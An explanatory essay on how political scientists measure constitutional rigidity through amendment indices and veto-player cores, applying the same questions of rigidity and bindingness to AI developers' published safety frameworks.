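# Measuring how rigid a rule is, from constitutional amendment indices to AI safety frameworks

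## What makes a rule rigid, and what an AI safety framework is

Constitutional rigidity is the difficulty of changing a constitution. Political scientists have tried for decades to measure it, so that they can compare countries and ask whether harder procedures lead to fewer amendments. Since 2023, several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published safety frameworks, which are policies on when a model is too dangerous to train or release and what the company will then do. The companies write these policies, revise them, and interpret them when a case comes up. Outsiders who rely on a framework would like to know how firm it is. This is close to what political scientists ask about constitutions, and their methods could also be applied to safety frameworks.

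### Flexible and rigid constitutions

The terms "rigid" and "flexible" come from James Bryce, a British jurist and politician, who proposed them in two lectures in 1884. Lawyers at the time divided constitutions into written and unwritten, but Bryce found the line blurry because custom grows up around every written constitution and every unwritten one includes some statutes. He preferred to classify constitutions by who can change them and how. A constitution is flexible if the ordinary legislature can alter it in the same way as any other law, and rigid if it ranks above other laws and only a special body or procedure can alter it. His main contemporary example of a flexible constitution was Britain's, under which an Act giving the vote to all householders has the same form as an Act for a railway between Manchester and Liverpool.

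The United States has a rigid constitution. The National Constitution Center explains that under Article V, either two-thirds of both houses of Congress or a convention called by two-thirds of the state legislatures must propose an amendment. Three-quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, must then ratify it, so 13 states can block any amendment. Justice Antonin Scalia calculated that less than 2 percent of the population could be enough to block one, though some have questioned his arithmetic.

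Bryce had two boxes. For measurement it is more useful to treat *rigidity* as a matter of degree: it is how hard a rule is to change. The *amendment rule* is the written procedure that people must follow to change a text, such as Article V. The *amendment rate* is a different sort of quantity, the number of formal changes divided by the years the text has been in force. The US Constitution has gained 27 amendments since 1789, so its rate in 2026 is

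27 / 237 ≈ 0.11 amendments a year,

or about one every nine years. The rate is a fact about what people did. Rigidity is about what they would have had to go through to do more.

### Hard to amend, rarely amended, long-lived, obeyed

A text can fit one of these four descriptions without fitting the others, though people often treat them as interchangeable. Britain is an example. In April 1883 the House of Commons passed an Explosives Act in a few hours, the House of Lords passed it straight afterwards, and royal assent came the next day. Bryce pointed out that Parliament could have abolished the Bill of Rights just as legally and just as fast. Although the procedure was about as easy as it could be, fundamental changes were few, and the main lines of English government had stayed the same in law since 1689 and 1701, about two centuries earlier. Bryce argued that a constitution's stability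 depends less on its form than on the social and economic forces behind it.

The wording of Article V of the US Constitution, which sets out the amendment procedure, has never changed. But the latest amendment dates from 1992, and the 34 years since then are nearly four times the average gap between amendments. Perhaps the procedure became harder as the union grew, since three-quarters of the original thirteen states was only ten. Or Americans may now agree on less, or have come to see amending the Constitution as something one does not do (political scientists call such shared attitudes amendment culture). The amendment rate alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

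A difficult amendment procedure does not guarantee that a constitution will last. Bryce compared a rigid constitution to an iron railway bridge, which shows no strain up to the load it was designed for and may then collapse all at once, as the Tay Bridge did in a storm in 1879. He thought the difficulty of amending the US Constitution might have helped cause the Civil War by preventing a legal settlement of the slavery question, though he acknowledged that nobody could be certain.

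Whether a rule is obeyed is a separate question from how hard it is to change. The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, forbids the states to deny anyone the vote because of race. It is as hard to repeal as any other part of the Constitution, and it remains in force unaltered. Southern states still kept the majority of their Black citizens from voting for most of a century.

A rule can also undergo *informal change*, in which its text stays the same but what it requires in practice changes. Bryce described how statutes, custom and court rulings fill the gaps in a rigid constitution until its wording no longer conveys its full effect. He also suggested that informal change may be more common where amendment is hard, because officials who need to act and cannot get an amendment in time will be tempted to stretch the existing wording. If he was right, some constitutions with very low amendment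 rates have still changed a good deal.

### What a safety framework contains

Developers use different names for these policies. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Most are built around a conditional rule. If tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place before it goes further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) draws on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to set out what a complete framework would cover: how the company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them against a stated tolerance, how it treats them, and who decides and who checks.

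The biology and chemistry clause in version 2 of OpenAI's framework, which the company announced in April 2025 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, shows how the parts fit together. The framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High under this clause if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards even during development.

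The capability level in this clause is a *threshold*, the level of model capability or risk at which a framework requires a stated action. OpenAI runs evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, to find out whether the model has reached it. The required safeguards include security controls that protect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from theft, and measures against misuse. Governance covers who makes these judgements. An internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI approves the descriptions of how each kind of harm might happen. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee decisions about a model's safety, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

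*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their frameworks, provides a scale for judging the clause's strength. It defines a *commitment* as a statement that commits the developer to a practice at any strength from "must" to "may". Plain present-tense statements are at the strongest end, so "we do not deploy" counts as much as "we must not deploy". But OpenAI interprets "meaningful" and "sufficiently", so it judges both whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

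The Critical threshold for cybersecurity began to matter in August 2026. A model reaches it if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested its upcoming model Astra and provisionally concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. Without waiting for a final finding, OpenAI paused the work on Astra that fell short of its stricter security requirements and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before deployment. Later that month, the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's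 *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The announcement alone does not establish whether the new rules will be stricter or looser.

Frameworks differ considerably in what they include. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve had deployment safeguards, some form of accountability, and a provision for updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, eight gave conditions for halting development, and seven committed to testing models in a way that brings out their full capabilities. These figures show only whether each element is present, not its quality. They also date quickly. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but by July 2026 the current version was *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), whose main chapters cover recommendations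 for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", periodic risk reports and governance.

### Who publishes frameworks

Anthropic released the first version of its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. The practice of a few companies became a broader pledge at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed up to a set of commitments, recorded in AGORA's database of AI governance documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate mitigation. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

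Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve developers with a published framework. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two were Magic and NVIDIA. Six original signatories are not on METR's list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

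The Seoul text also has something like an amendment rule. The companies' approaches "may evolve", provided the companies make the changes public and give their reasons. They don't need a majority, a waiting period or anyone else's consent. The commitments were voluntary, and Anthropic (2026) still called its own policy a "voluntary framework" in February 2026, although the European Union and California have since attached some legal duties to revision. By Bryce's test a typical framework looks flexible, since the company that wrote it can rewrite it, but Britain's constitution was also flexible by that test and changed little.

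### What there is to measure

One way to measure how hard a safety framework is to change, and how far it binds the company that wrote it, is to score its written revision procedure: who must approve a change, by what majority, and after what notice. Anyone can do this on the day a framework is published, before it has any history to examine. But the same method would have wrongly predicted constant upheaval in Britain, where Parliament can change the constitution by ordinary legislation.

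Another approach is to examine the record of revisions, which at least covers changes that actually happened. For safety frameworks, this record is short because the oldest is only about three years old, and a simple count gives a corrected typo the same weight as a dropped promise. A count also misses informal change, which one can detect only by looking at what the company did when a model came near a threshold. Outsiders care most about this practice, but it is also the hardest thing for them to observe, because such cases are few and much of the evidence comes from the company itself.

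*Bindingness* is how far a policy constrains its author when following it is against the author's interests. It is broader than rigidity because a company can escape a promise without rewriting it. The company can word the promise so loosely that it requires nothing. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development. Nobody could break a commitment worded that way, so it would constrain no one even if it were impossible to amend. The company can also read its threshold generously, decide that the model falls just short, and carry on, or it can simply fail to comply if nobody is in a position to object.

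A text that is easy to change may still bind. When Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company can change the contents at any time, so everything depends on trust. He is right that the policy is easy to change, but how much it binds depends on what Anthropic would lose by changing it. If publicly weakening a commitment would lose a company staff, customers or the goodwill of regulators, the company may keep the commitment for that reason, even if no procedure prevents the change.

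The definition includes the words "when following it is costly" because an observer learns nothing from a promise to do what one would have done anyway. In November 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, while it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models that month so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Both companies gave something up, but a chief executive who is worried about a model can hold it back under any framework, or without one. Either decision is therefore evidence of bindingness only if a commitment in the company's framework called for the pause and the company would have gone ahead without that commitment.

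## Scoring an amendment procedure by its steps and majorities

A researcher can estimate how hard a constitution is to change by listing the steps in its amendment procedure, noting the majority each step needs, and turning the list into a number. Political scientists have built more than half a dozen such indices since the 1990s. The best-known ones all rank the United States constitution as the hardest, or among the hardest, to amend. Their rankings of other countries differ quite a lot, even though they all draw on the same kind of public documents.

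### Why start from the text

Anyone who doubts a score can look up the amendment article and score it again. Scoring doesn't require a record of past amendments, so drafters can also use it to choose between procedures their country has never tried.

Scoring a procedure only from the constitution's text also avoids circular reasoning. If a researcher wants to test whether hard procedures lead to fewer amendments, measuring hardness partly by how rarely people amend assumes the answer. Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, criticizes a 2009 index by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton on these grounds, because it combines the written procedure with the frequency of amendments. Researchers can use a text-only score to test the connection because the score could turn out to be unrelated to the amendment rate. The results of those tests are disputed. Ginsburg and Melton themselves concluded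 in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) that the amendment rate under a country's previous constitution predicts change better than the written rule does.

### Donald Lutz's index

The most influential index comes from the political scientist Donald Lutz. In *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment*, Lutz (1994) examined all the amendments that the fifty American states had made to their constitutions since 1776, then checked the patterns against 32 national constitutions. The states are a sensible place to look for the effect of procedure because they share a legal and political setting and amend far more often than the country as a whole does.

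Lutz first broke each procedure into separate requirements. Dixon and Holden (2011), in *Constitutional Amendment Rules*, count 70 possible requirements in his scheme and sort them into legislative majorities, referendums, and double passage (having to pass the same amendment more than once). Lutz then weighted each requirement, using the experience of the states to judge how much harder one is than another. Finally, he added up the weights of all the requirements a country sets for initiating and approving an amendment. The weights are cardinal, meaning that their ratios matter as well as their order. For example, passing two houses counts as exactly twice as hard as passing one.

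Some algebra shows which comparisons depend on the weights. Write h(m) for the weight of a vote in one house by majority m, and s(m) for the weight of ratification by a share m of the states. An American amendment that starts in Congress then scores

2 × h(2/3) + s(3/4).

Germany requires a two-thirds majority in both chambers and no ratification afterward, so it scores 2 × h(2/3). New Zealand requires an ordinary majority in its single house, so it scores h(1/2). The United States scores higher than Germany, and Germany higher than New Zealand, for any positive weights, as long as a larger majority never weighs less than a smaller one.

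Australia's procedure is harder to rank against the American one. It requires majorities in both houses and then a referendum, which must win a majority of voters nationwide and in most of the states. Which procedure is easier depends on how much weight such a referendum gets relative to s(3/4), and nobody can determine that just by reading the two constitutions. Lutz needed evidence from the American states to make such comparisons.

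In his 2022 essay *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, Richard Albert, a scholar of constitutional law, recounts that Lutz found the American procedure harder than the Japanese one. Yet Japan has never amended its constitution, which came into force in 1947, while the United States has ratified six amendments since then. This does not contradict the score, since the Japanese may have tried less hard to amend their constitution, or agreed less, than the Americans.

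### One country worked through

With 70 weights, it is hard to see where a score comes from. In 2004, La Porta and colleagues used a much cruder scale, which Tsebelis reproduces and which is short enough to apply in full. It gives one point for each of seven possible requirements. The table applies the scale to the United States, once for amendments proposed by Congress and once for those proposed by a national convention, and to New Zealand.

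| Requirement | US, through Congress | US, through a convention | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the legislature | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Approval by the head of state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Referendum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| More than 66 percent of the legislature | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both houses | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two consecutive legislative terms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority of the state legislatures | 1 | 1 | 0 |
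| **Total** | **4** | **1** | **1** |

The United States gets 4 points for its amendment route through Congress, the top of the range La Porta and colleagues used. The president has no part in the procedure and there is no national vote, so those two rows are empty. New Zealand gets the minimum score.

Even this simple scoring requires some judgement. New Zealand bills need royal assent, which is counted as a formality and given a zero in the second row. A stricter coder would give New Zealand 2 points. The equal weights are also crude. The United States gets one point for its second house and one for the states, although winning over the legislatures of 38 states is surely harder. Lutz's weights were an attempt to improve on this. The odd result in the convention column comes from a different problem, which affects any additive index.

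### Lijphart and Lorenz

In 1999 Arend Lijphart, a political scientist who compares democracies, used a simpler scale that sorted countries into four classes by the majority an amendment needs. In the lowest class, which includes New Zealand and Britain, an ordinary majority is enough. Amendments need more than an ordinary majority but less than two-thirds in the second class, two-thirds in the third, and more than two-thirds in the top class. Such a scale ranks the classes without measuring how much harder one is than another, and coders will seldom disagree about whether a text requires three-fifths or two-thirds.

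Scorers may still disagree about how to treat procedures in which several bodies vote. Albert lists eight countries in Lijphart's top class: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and the United States. Australia is included although every vote in its procedure is decided by majority, so Lijphart must have treated a national majority combined with majorities in most states as equivalent to a very large majority. Germany is included and Belgium is not, although both require two-thirds in two chambers. The difference is probably that Germany's upper chamber represents the state governments and often has a different party balance from the lower one. That distinction is reasonable, but it requires some knowledge of German politics as well as the German amendment article.

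According to Tsebelis, Astrid Lorenz's 2005 index of 39 constitutions draws on indices by Lutz, Lijphart, and Anckar and Karvonen, and combines the type of majority with the number of voting arenas or actors. A voting arena is any setting where a separate vote has to succeed, such as a chamber, a referendum or the states.

Her top-ranked country is Belgium. The Belgian parliament first has to declare which articles are open to revision. This dissolves both chambers, and after an election the new chambers must approve the amendment by a two-thirds majority. An index based only on the largest majority required would leave out the first parliament's vote and the election.

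### How far the rankings disagree

| Index | What it scores | Hardest to amend | Place of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lutz, 1994 | Weighted sum of the steps | Yugoslavia | Second |
| Lijphart, 1999 | Size of the majority, in four classes | Eight countries, tied | In the tied top class |
| Lorenz, 2005 | Majorities combined with the number of voting arenas | Belgium | Second, tied with Bolivia |

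Accounts of Lutz's ranking vary. Tibbitts, in *Is the United States Constitution Too Difficult to Amend?*, says Lutz ranked the American procedure second in difficulty, whereas Albert's essay lists it as the hardest of the 32. Yugoslavia ranked first but has since broken up, so the United States leads among the surviving constitutions. Lorenz ranks the Netherlands next after the United States and Bolivia, followed by a tie between Australia, Denmark and Japan.

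Ginsburg and Melton compared a larger set of indices in pairs. A correlation of 1 means that two indices' scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Tsebelis reports that only three pairs had a correlation above 0.5: Lorenz with Lutz, Lijphart with Lorenz, and Lijphart with Anckar and Karvonen. The two best-known indices, Lutz and Lijphart, did not correlate above 0.5 with each other. The indices agree poorly for measures that are supposed to capture the same property.

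Drafters can protect a constitution by requiring a larger majority in one body, agreement from more bodies, or a second vote after an election. A country that relies on large majorities will look rigid to Lijphart, while one that relies on repeated votes will look rigid to Lorenz. Both have read the text correctly, but they disagree about what makes a procedure difficult, and there is no agreed way to weigh an extra chamber against an extra ten percentage points in the required majority.

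The scores are still useful for broad comparisons. New Zealand's constitution, for example, is easier to amend than that of the United States by any sensible scheme. But the indices don't support a fine ranking, and in particular they don't support the popular claim that the US Constitution is the hardest in the world to amend. Albert, in *The Difficulty of Constitutional Amendment in Canada*, argues that Canada's may be even harder, partly because of Supreme Court decisions that no index of the written procedure would reflect.

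### Which faults better coding could mend

Lutz's weights come from American states, and some national procedures have no counterpart there. No state sends its amendments to its counties for ratification, for example. The states' record therefore provides little evidence for the weight of s(3/4), which accounts for the whole difference between the American and German scores. Lorenz tried to apply the index to new countries, but Tsebelis notes that she did not succeed. The weights also bring back some of the circularity that scoring the text was meant to avoid. If they reflect how readily states amended under each requirement, the states' scores already contain information about the outcome. The national constitutions are a fairer test because Lutz did not use them to set the weights.

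Researchers can't estimate the weights afresh from national data, because with 70 possible requirements and 32 countries there are more unknowns than observations. Even the 94 democracies in Tsebelis's own dataset would leave little more than one country for each weight. Dixon and Holden avoid weights in their work on the American states. They rank procedures from 1 (easiest) to 20 (hardest) by comparing the rules on popular initiatives first, then the legislative majority, and finally the majority in the popular vote, using each later criterion only to separate states that tie on the earlier ones. They don't have to claim that two houses are exactly twice as hard as one, but they do have to make another strong assumption, that the smallest difference in the initiative rule matters more than any difference in the legislative majority. Better coding will not solve this problem, but a researcher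 can try many sets of weights and report only the comparisons that hold under all of them, such as the one between the United States and Germany.

Alternative routes are an easier problem to solve. Tsebelis notes that many constitutions offer more than one procedure, for instance a smaller majority in the legislature if a referendum supports the change. An extra route can never make amendment harder, because using it is optional. Yet a coder who adds up every requirement in the article will give a country with two routes a higher score than a country with only one of them. Coders can avoid this by scoring each route separately and taking the lowest total. Tsebelis built his index of who can block a change partly to handle such alternatives.

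The American example shows that the lowest total can also mislead. On the scale of La Porta and colleagues, the convention route scores 1 and the route through Congress scores 4, so using the lowest total would drop the United States to the level of New Zealand. But the scale gives no points for the supermajority of states needed both to call the convention and to ratify the result, or for the fact that nobody has ever amended the Constitution this way. Using the lowest total works only if the scale describes every route about equally well.

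Even with a perfect scale, a procedure with more than one route is hard to score, because the easiest route may depend on the proposal. A popular reform that the opposition dislikes will pass more easily by referendum, while a technical reform that all the party leaders want will pass more easily in parliament. A coder can record both routes but cannot predict which one people will take.

Amendment rules that vary from clause to clause are a problem for any index that gives a country one number. Under Article V of the US Constitution, for example, no state can lose its equal representation in the Senate without its own consent, so a single state has a veto on that subject. Coders can score each clause separately, which takes longer but needs no new method. Combining those scores into one number for the country is harder. In an average over all clauses, the few that matter would be obscured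 by many minor ones, and weighting the clauses by importance requires a theory of what is important. It is probably better to keep the separate scores and compare countries subject by subject.

Comparing by subject also helps account for differences in what countries put in their constitutions, which an index of amendment rules cannot capture. Tsebelis gives the example of electoral systems. Slovenia requires a two-thirds majority to change its system, while France can do so through ordinary legislation. France replaced plurality voting with proportional representation in 1985 and went back to plurality in 1986. Greece allows a change by an ordinary majority, but if the new law gets less than two-thirds in parliament, it applies only from the election after next. Because the party that passes it cannot be sure of benefiting, this delay may well restrain parties as much as requiring a larger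 majority would. An index that records only the votes would not count the delay as an obstacle.

Some constitutions have clauses that no procedure can lawfully change. France protects its republican form of government this way, Brazil its federalism, Germany human dignity, and Turkey its flag and national anthem, according to Albert's *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*. On an additive scale, such a clause would have an infinite score, which would make the constitution's average infinite too. Leaving these clauses out understates rigidity, while adding a fixed number of points for having any gives Turkey's protection of its anthem the same weight as Brazil's protection of federalism.

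Listing the protected subjects separately solves most of this. The coder should also record when a protection expires. Article V of the US Constitution, for example, barred amendments to the clause on importing enslaved people and to another on taxation only until 1808. It also matters whether the ban covers itself, because if it doesn't, a legislature might repeal the ban by the normal procedure and then amend the clause it protected. Coding cannot settle the scope of a phrase like "republican form of government", which politicians and judges have to decide. A ban also doesn't guarantee that the protected text will last. The Fundamental Constitutions of Carolina, which John Locke wrote in the seventeenth century, declared all 120 of its articles unalterable forever. It would get the highest possible score on any index of the text, but it is no longer in force, and the two states that Carolina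 became have their own constitutions.

Two-thirds of a large assembly is usually harder to get than two-thirds of a small committee, but an index that records only "two-thirds" gives them the same score. Dixon and Holden call this the denominator problem. One reason they give is that reaching a decision takes more work in a larger body, since each new member has to have a say, the others have to respond, and more people might hold out for a better deal.

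The other reason is statistical. Suppose each member votes by tossing a coin, with heads for the amendment. In a body of six, a two-thirds majority takes four heads, and 22 of the 64 possible outcomes have at least four, so the amendment passes 34 percent of the time. In a body of 12 it passes 19 percent of the time, in a body of 24 about 8 percent, and in a body of 100 less than 1 percent. Large groups rarely stray far from an even split unless opinion leans one way. If a safety framework required two-thirds of a six-member board to approve each revision, the rule would look as strict on paper as a two-thirds rule in a parliament, but it would be much easier to satisfy.

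The same reasoning applies to the growth in the number of US states. Rosalind Dixon has estimated that the modern equivalent of the original three-quarters rule would be about 62 percent, or 31 of the 50 states instead of 38. A simple model in which each state decides by coin toss gives a similar answer. At least ten of thirteen states would say yes 4.6 percent of the time, at least 31 of 50 about 6 percent of the time, and at least 38 of 50 roughly 0.015 percent of the time. On this model, ratification is now some three hundred times less likely than it was with thirteen states, although the text of Article V has not changed.

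The arithmetic treats the votes of states and legislators as coin tosses, which they are not, and the evidence from actual amendments is weaker. Dixon and Holden collected data for 41 American states and report a clear negative relationship between the size of the legislature and the rate of amendment. In their regression on state totals, however, an increase of one standard deviation in legislature size was associated with only 0.143 fewer amendments a year, against an average of 1.37, and the result was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.166). States with larger populations had more amendments, the opposite of what they had predicted.

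A likely reason is that legislators vote in blocs. If all 600 members of a chamber follow one of two party leaders, the chamber effectively has two members. The size of each body is also public, so it is easy to add to an index, but adding it will overstate the difficulty of amendment wherever parties are disciplined. A coder could correct for this by including the strength of the parties, but the score would then change at every election even if the amendment rule stayed the same.

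## Scoring an amendment procedure by who can block a change

George Tsebelis, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, accepts that a constitution can become easier or harder to amend when the politicians change, even if its text stays the same. His theory starts from the people who have to agree to an amendment and what each of them wants, and it explains when an extra requirement makes a difference. His published index scores only the written procedure, because nobody can measure what those people want across a hundred countries.

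A *veto player* is a person or body whose agreement is required for a change. Tsebelis, in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), counts the House, the Senate and the president as the three veto players for ordinary American laws. A parliament that decides by shifting majorities is one veto player, however many members it has, because no single member's vote is necessary. If three parties form a stable coalition and each is needed for the majority, the parliament has three veto players, and change becomes harder even though the rules are the same.

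### The core

Tsebelis measures rigidity by the size of a constitution's *core*, a term he takes from game theory. The core is the set of existing rules that the required actors cannot agree to replace, given the amendment rule and given what they want. (Constitutional lawyers use the same word for clauses that no procedure can lawfully change, which is a different idea.)

*An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, the theoretical chapter of *Changing the Rules* (Tsebelis, 2025), uses the example of a legislature whose seven members sit at points 1 to 7 on a line, which could represent how much power the president should have. Each member prefers whichever option is closer to their own position, and an amendment needs five votes. If the existing rule is at 3, a proposal to move it left loses the votes of members 3 to 7, and a proposal to move it right loses those of members 1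 to 3. Neither can get five votes, so the rule stays. The same is true of any rule between 3 and 5, and this range is called the core. If an amendment needs six votes, the core runs from 2 to 6.

A larger core makes a text more rigid because it locks in more of the rules the text might contain. It also limits the effect of a change in opinion. Suppose members 3 to 7 all move to the right, with the last three ending up further right than any member was before, while members 1 and 2 stay where they were. If an amendment needs five votes, only the rules between member 3's old and new positions become open to change. If it needs six, none do, because any amendment to the right needs the vote of member 2, who has not moved.

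The core can also shrink without any change to the amendment rule. Before 1994 a Mexican party, the PRI, had enough seats to amend the constitution alone. It could replace any rule it disliked, so the core was no larger than the party's own position.

### An example on a line from 0 to 100

Take an assembly whose members are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and let q be the share of votes an amendment needs. If the existing rule is at x, the members above it will support a small move upward, and they make up (100 − x)/100 of the assembly. The members below it, who make up x/100, will support a small move downward. The rule is stuck when both shares are less than q, so the core runs from

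100 × (1 − q) to 100 × q.

With a simple majority, only a rule at exactly 50 is safe from amendment. The core widens to 40 to 60 with a three-fifths rule, 33 to 67 with two-thirds, and 25 to 75 with three-quarters. With unanimity, it covers the whole line.

Until 1987, governments in the European Union's Council of Ministers decided by unanimity in practice, which brought the Union close to the unanimity case. The Single European Act then introduced qualified majority voting. Tsebelis credits this change with the hundreds of pieces of legislation that followed and the completion of the single market within five years.

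Suppose the president must also agree to any amendment. A president at 50 doesn't change the core, which is still 33 to 67. If the existing rule is at 20, two-thirds of the assembly and the president both want to move it up. If it is at 80, both want to move it down. Between 33 and 67, the assembly was already deadlocked.

A president at 80 changes the core, which now runs from 33 to 80. If the existing rule is at 75, three-quarters of the assembly want to move it down, but the president wants to move it up, so it stays. Above 80, the president also wants to move the rule down, so it can change.

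This president also limits how far an amendment can move rules that lie outside the core. A member at 67 casts the deciding vote on a proposal to move a rule down, and will accept the new rule only if it is closer to 67 than the old one. The president, at 80, will accept a new rule only if it is closer to 80 than the old one. The table gives the furthest an amendment could move each of three existing rules.

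| Existing rule | President at 50 | President at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | No change possible | No change possible |
| 75 | Down to 58 | No change possible |
| 90 | Down to 43 | Down to 70 |

So a larger core makes amendments less frequent, and those that still pass tend to be smaller.

### When a veto player adds nothing

Tsebelis calls the president at 50 *absorbed*. If one veto player's position is between those of two others, any change that both of the others prefer will also suit the one in the middle, so the middle player's veto blocks nothing new. The same is true for several issues at once, as long as the new player's position lies within the area the others span.

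In ordinary French policymaking, the president's power to refuse to sign government ordinances hardly matters when he comes from the parliamentary majority, because his veto is absorbed. In the 1980s François Mitterrand, a Socialist president, faced a right-wing majority and refused to sign its ordinances, so the majority had to pass the same measures as laws, which he could not veto. His formal powers had not changed, but he was no longer absorbed because he and the majority now disagreed.

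An index based only on a constitution's text cannot detect absorption. Two constitutions might both require the president's consent, but in one of them the requirement may have no effect because the president would block only changes that someone else would block anyway. Similarly, a company board's veto adds no constraint if its members all think like the management. A veto that has no effect now may become important later if someone with different views takes over the office.

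### Alternative routes and referendums

Adding a requirement can enlarge the core or leave it unchanged, but never shrink it. Adding a route can only shrink the core or leave it unchanged, because a rule is safe only if it is safe under every route. The core of the whole procedure is therefore the overlap of the cores of the separate routes.

In the example with a president at 80, suppose the constitution also lets three-quarters of the assembly amend it without the president. The core of the first route runs from 33 to 80, and the core of the second runs from 25 to 75. A rule is protected only if it lies in both cores, which overlap from 33 to 75, so adding the second route opens rules between 75 and 80 to change.

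Constitutions deal with many issues, and with more than one issue a simple majority usually has no core. When three equal parties divide a budget, for example, two of them can always take the third's share and split it, so no division is safe from a new majority. A core exists again if the rule requires a large enough qualified majority. For seven legislators and a five-vote rule, Tsebelis draws every line that has two legislators on one side and the other five on the line or on the other side. For any rule on the side with the two, those five would prefer some rule on the line, so that side is cut away. The core is the area left after all the cuts.

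Voters in a referendum decide by simple majority, so Tsebelis analyses referendums with the *win-set*, the set of alternatives that can defeat the existing rule. In a large electorate, the win-set is close to a circle around a central point of opinion, with the existing rule on its edge. On the line from 0 to 100, if opinion centres on 50 and the existing rule is at 90, any proposal between 10 and 90 will win. This gives whoever writes the question a good deal of power. A government that prefers 20 can get exactly that, while one that prefers 0 has to moderate its proposal to just above 10.

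A referendum can make amendment easier if it replaces the parliamentary vote, but not if it is an additional requirement. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, has warned that a government without the qualified majority it needs in parliament may be tempted to go straight to the voters. The book's *Introduction* describes how President de Gaulle held a referendum in France in 1962 on electing the president directly. He did so without the recommendation from the government or the two houses that the constitution required. Most constitutional scholars in France called this unconstitutional, but they dropped their objection after the voters approved the change.

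### From the core to an index

Calculating a country's core requires knowing every veto player's position, which depends on the subject of the amendment. Tsebelis instead builds his index by adding up the share of votes required in each elected body that has to approve. A simple majority counts as 0.5 and a two-thirds majority as 0.667. A referendum, the consent of an elected president, and a second simple-majority vote after an election each add 0.5.

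A second chamber counts for less than a wholly separate body, because the same parties usually sit in both. Tsebelis takes the difference between each party's share of seats in the two chambers, squares these differences, adds them up and takes the square root. If two parties split one chamber 60 to 40 and the other 50 to 50, the distance is

√(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14,

and he multiplies the required majority by 1.14. Two chambers with identical party shares count as one, which is a crude form of absorption.

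All other provisions, such as quorums, waiting periods and repeated readings, add or subtract 0.01 each. When a constitution has several amendment procedures, Tsebelis scores the first one in the text and subtracts 0.01 for each alternative. He ignores special procedures for particular articles.

*Appendix II* (Tsebelis, 2025) lists the formula and score for every country in the book. Here are some of them, with the small adjustments combined.

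| Country | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Germany | 2/3 × 1.281 + 0.01 | 0.864 |
| Greece | 0.5 + 3/5 | 1.10 |
| Mexico | 2/3 × 1.083 + 0.5 − 0.01 | 1.212 |
| Japan | 2/3 × 1.208 + 0.5 + 0.01 | 1.315 |
| United States | 2/3 × 1.123 + 3/4 − 0.01 | 1.489 |
| Denmark | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.01 | 1.51 |

Denmark scores slightly higher than the United States, although it never requires more than a simple majority. Its parliament has to pass the amendment, a newly elected parliament has to pass it again, and then voters have to approve it, with at least 40 percent of the electorate in favour. Lijphart's scale, which is based on the size of the majority required, doesn't put Denmark in its top class.

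Adding up bodies and majorities seems sensible because the people who write constitutions tend to substitute one for the other. Among countries that require approval from a single body, 89 percent require at least a two-thirds majority in it. The figure falls to 63 percent with two bodies and 52 percent with three. This is one reason the earlier indices agree so poorly. According to the book's chapter *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, Tsebelis's scores correlate at 0.62 with Lutz's across the 23 countries they share, but at only 0.23 with Lijphart's across 26.

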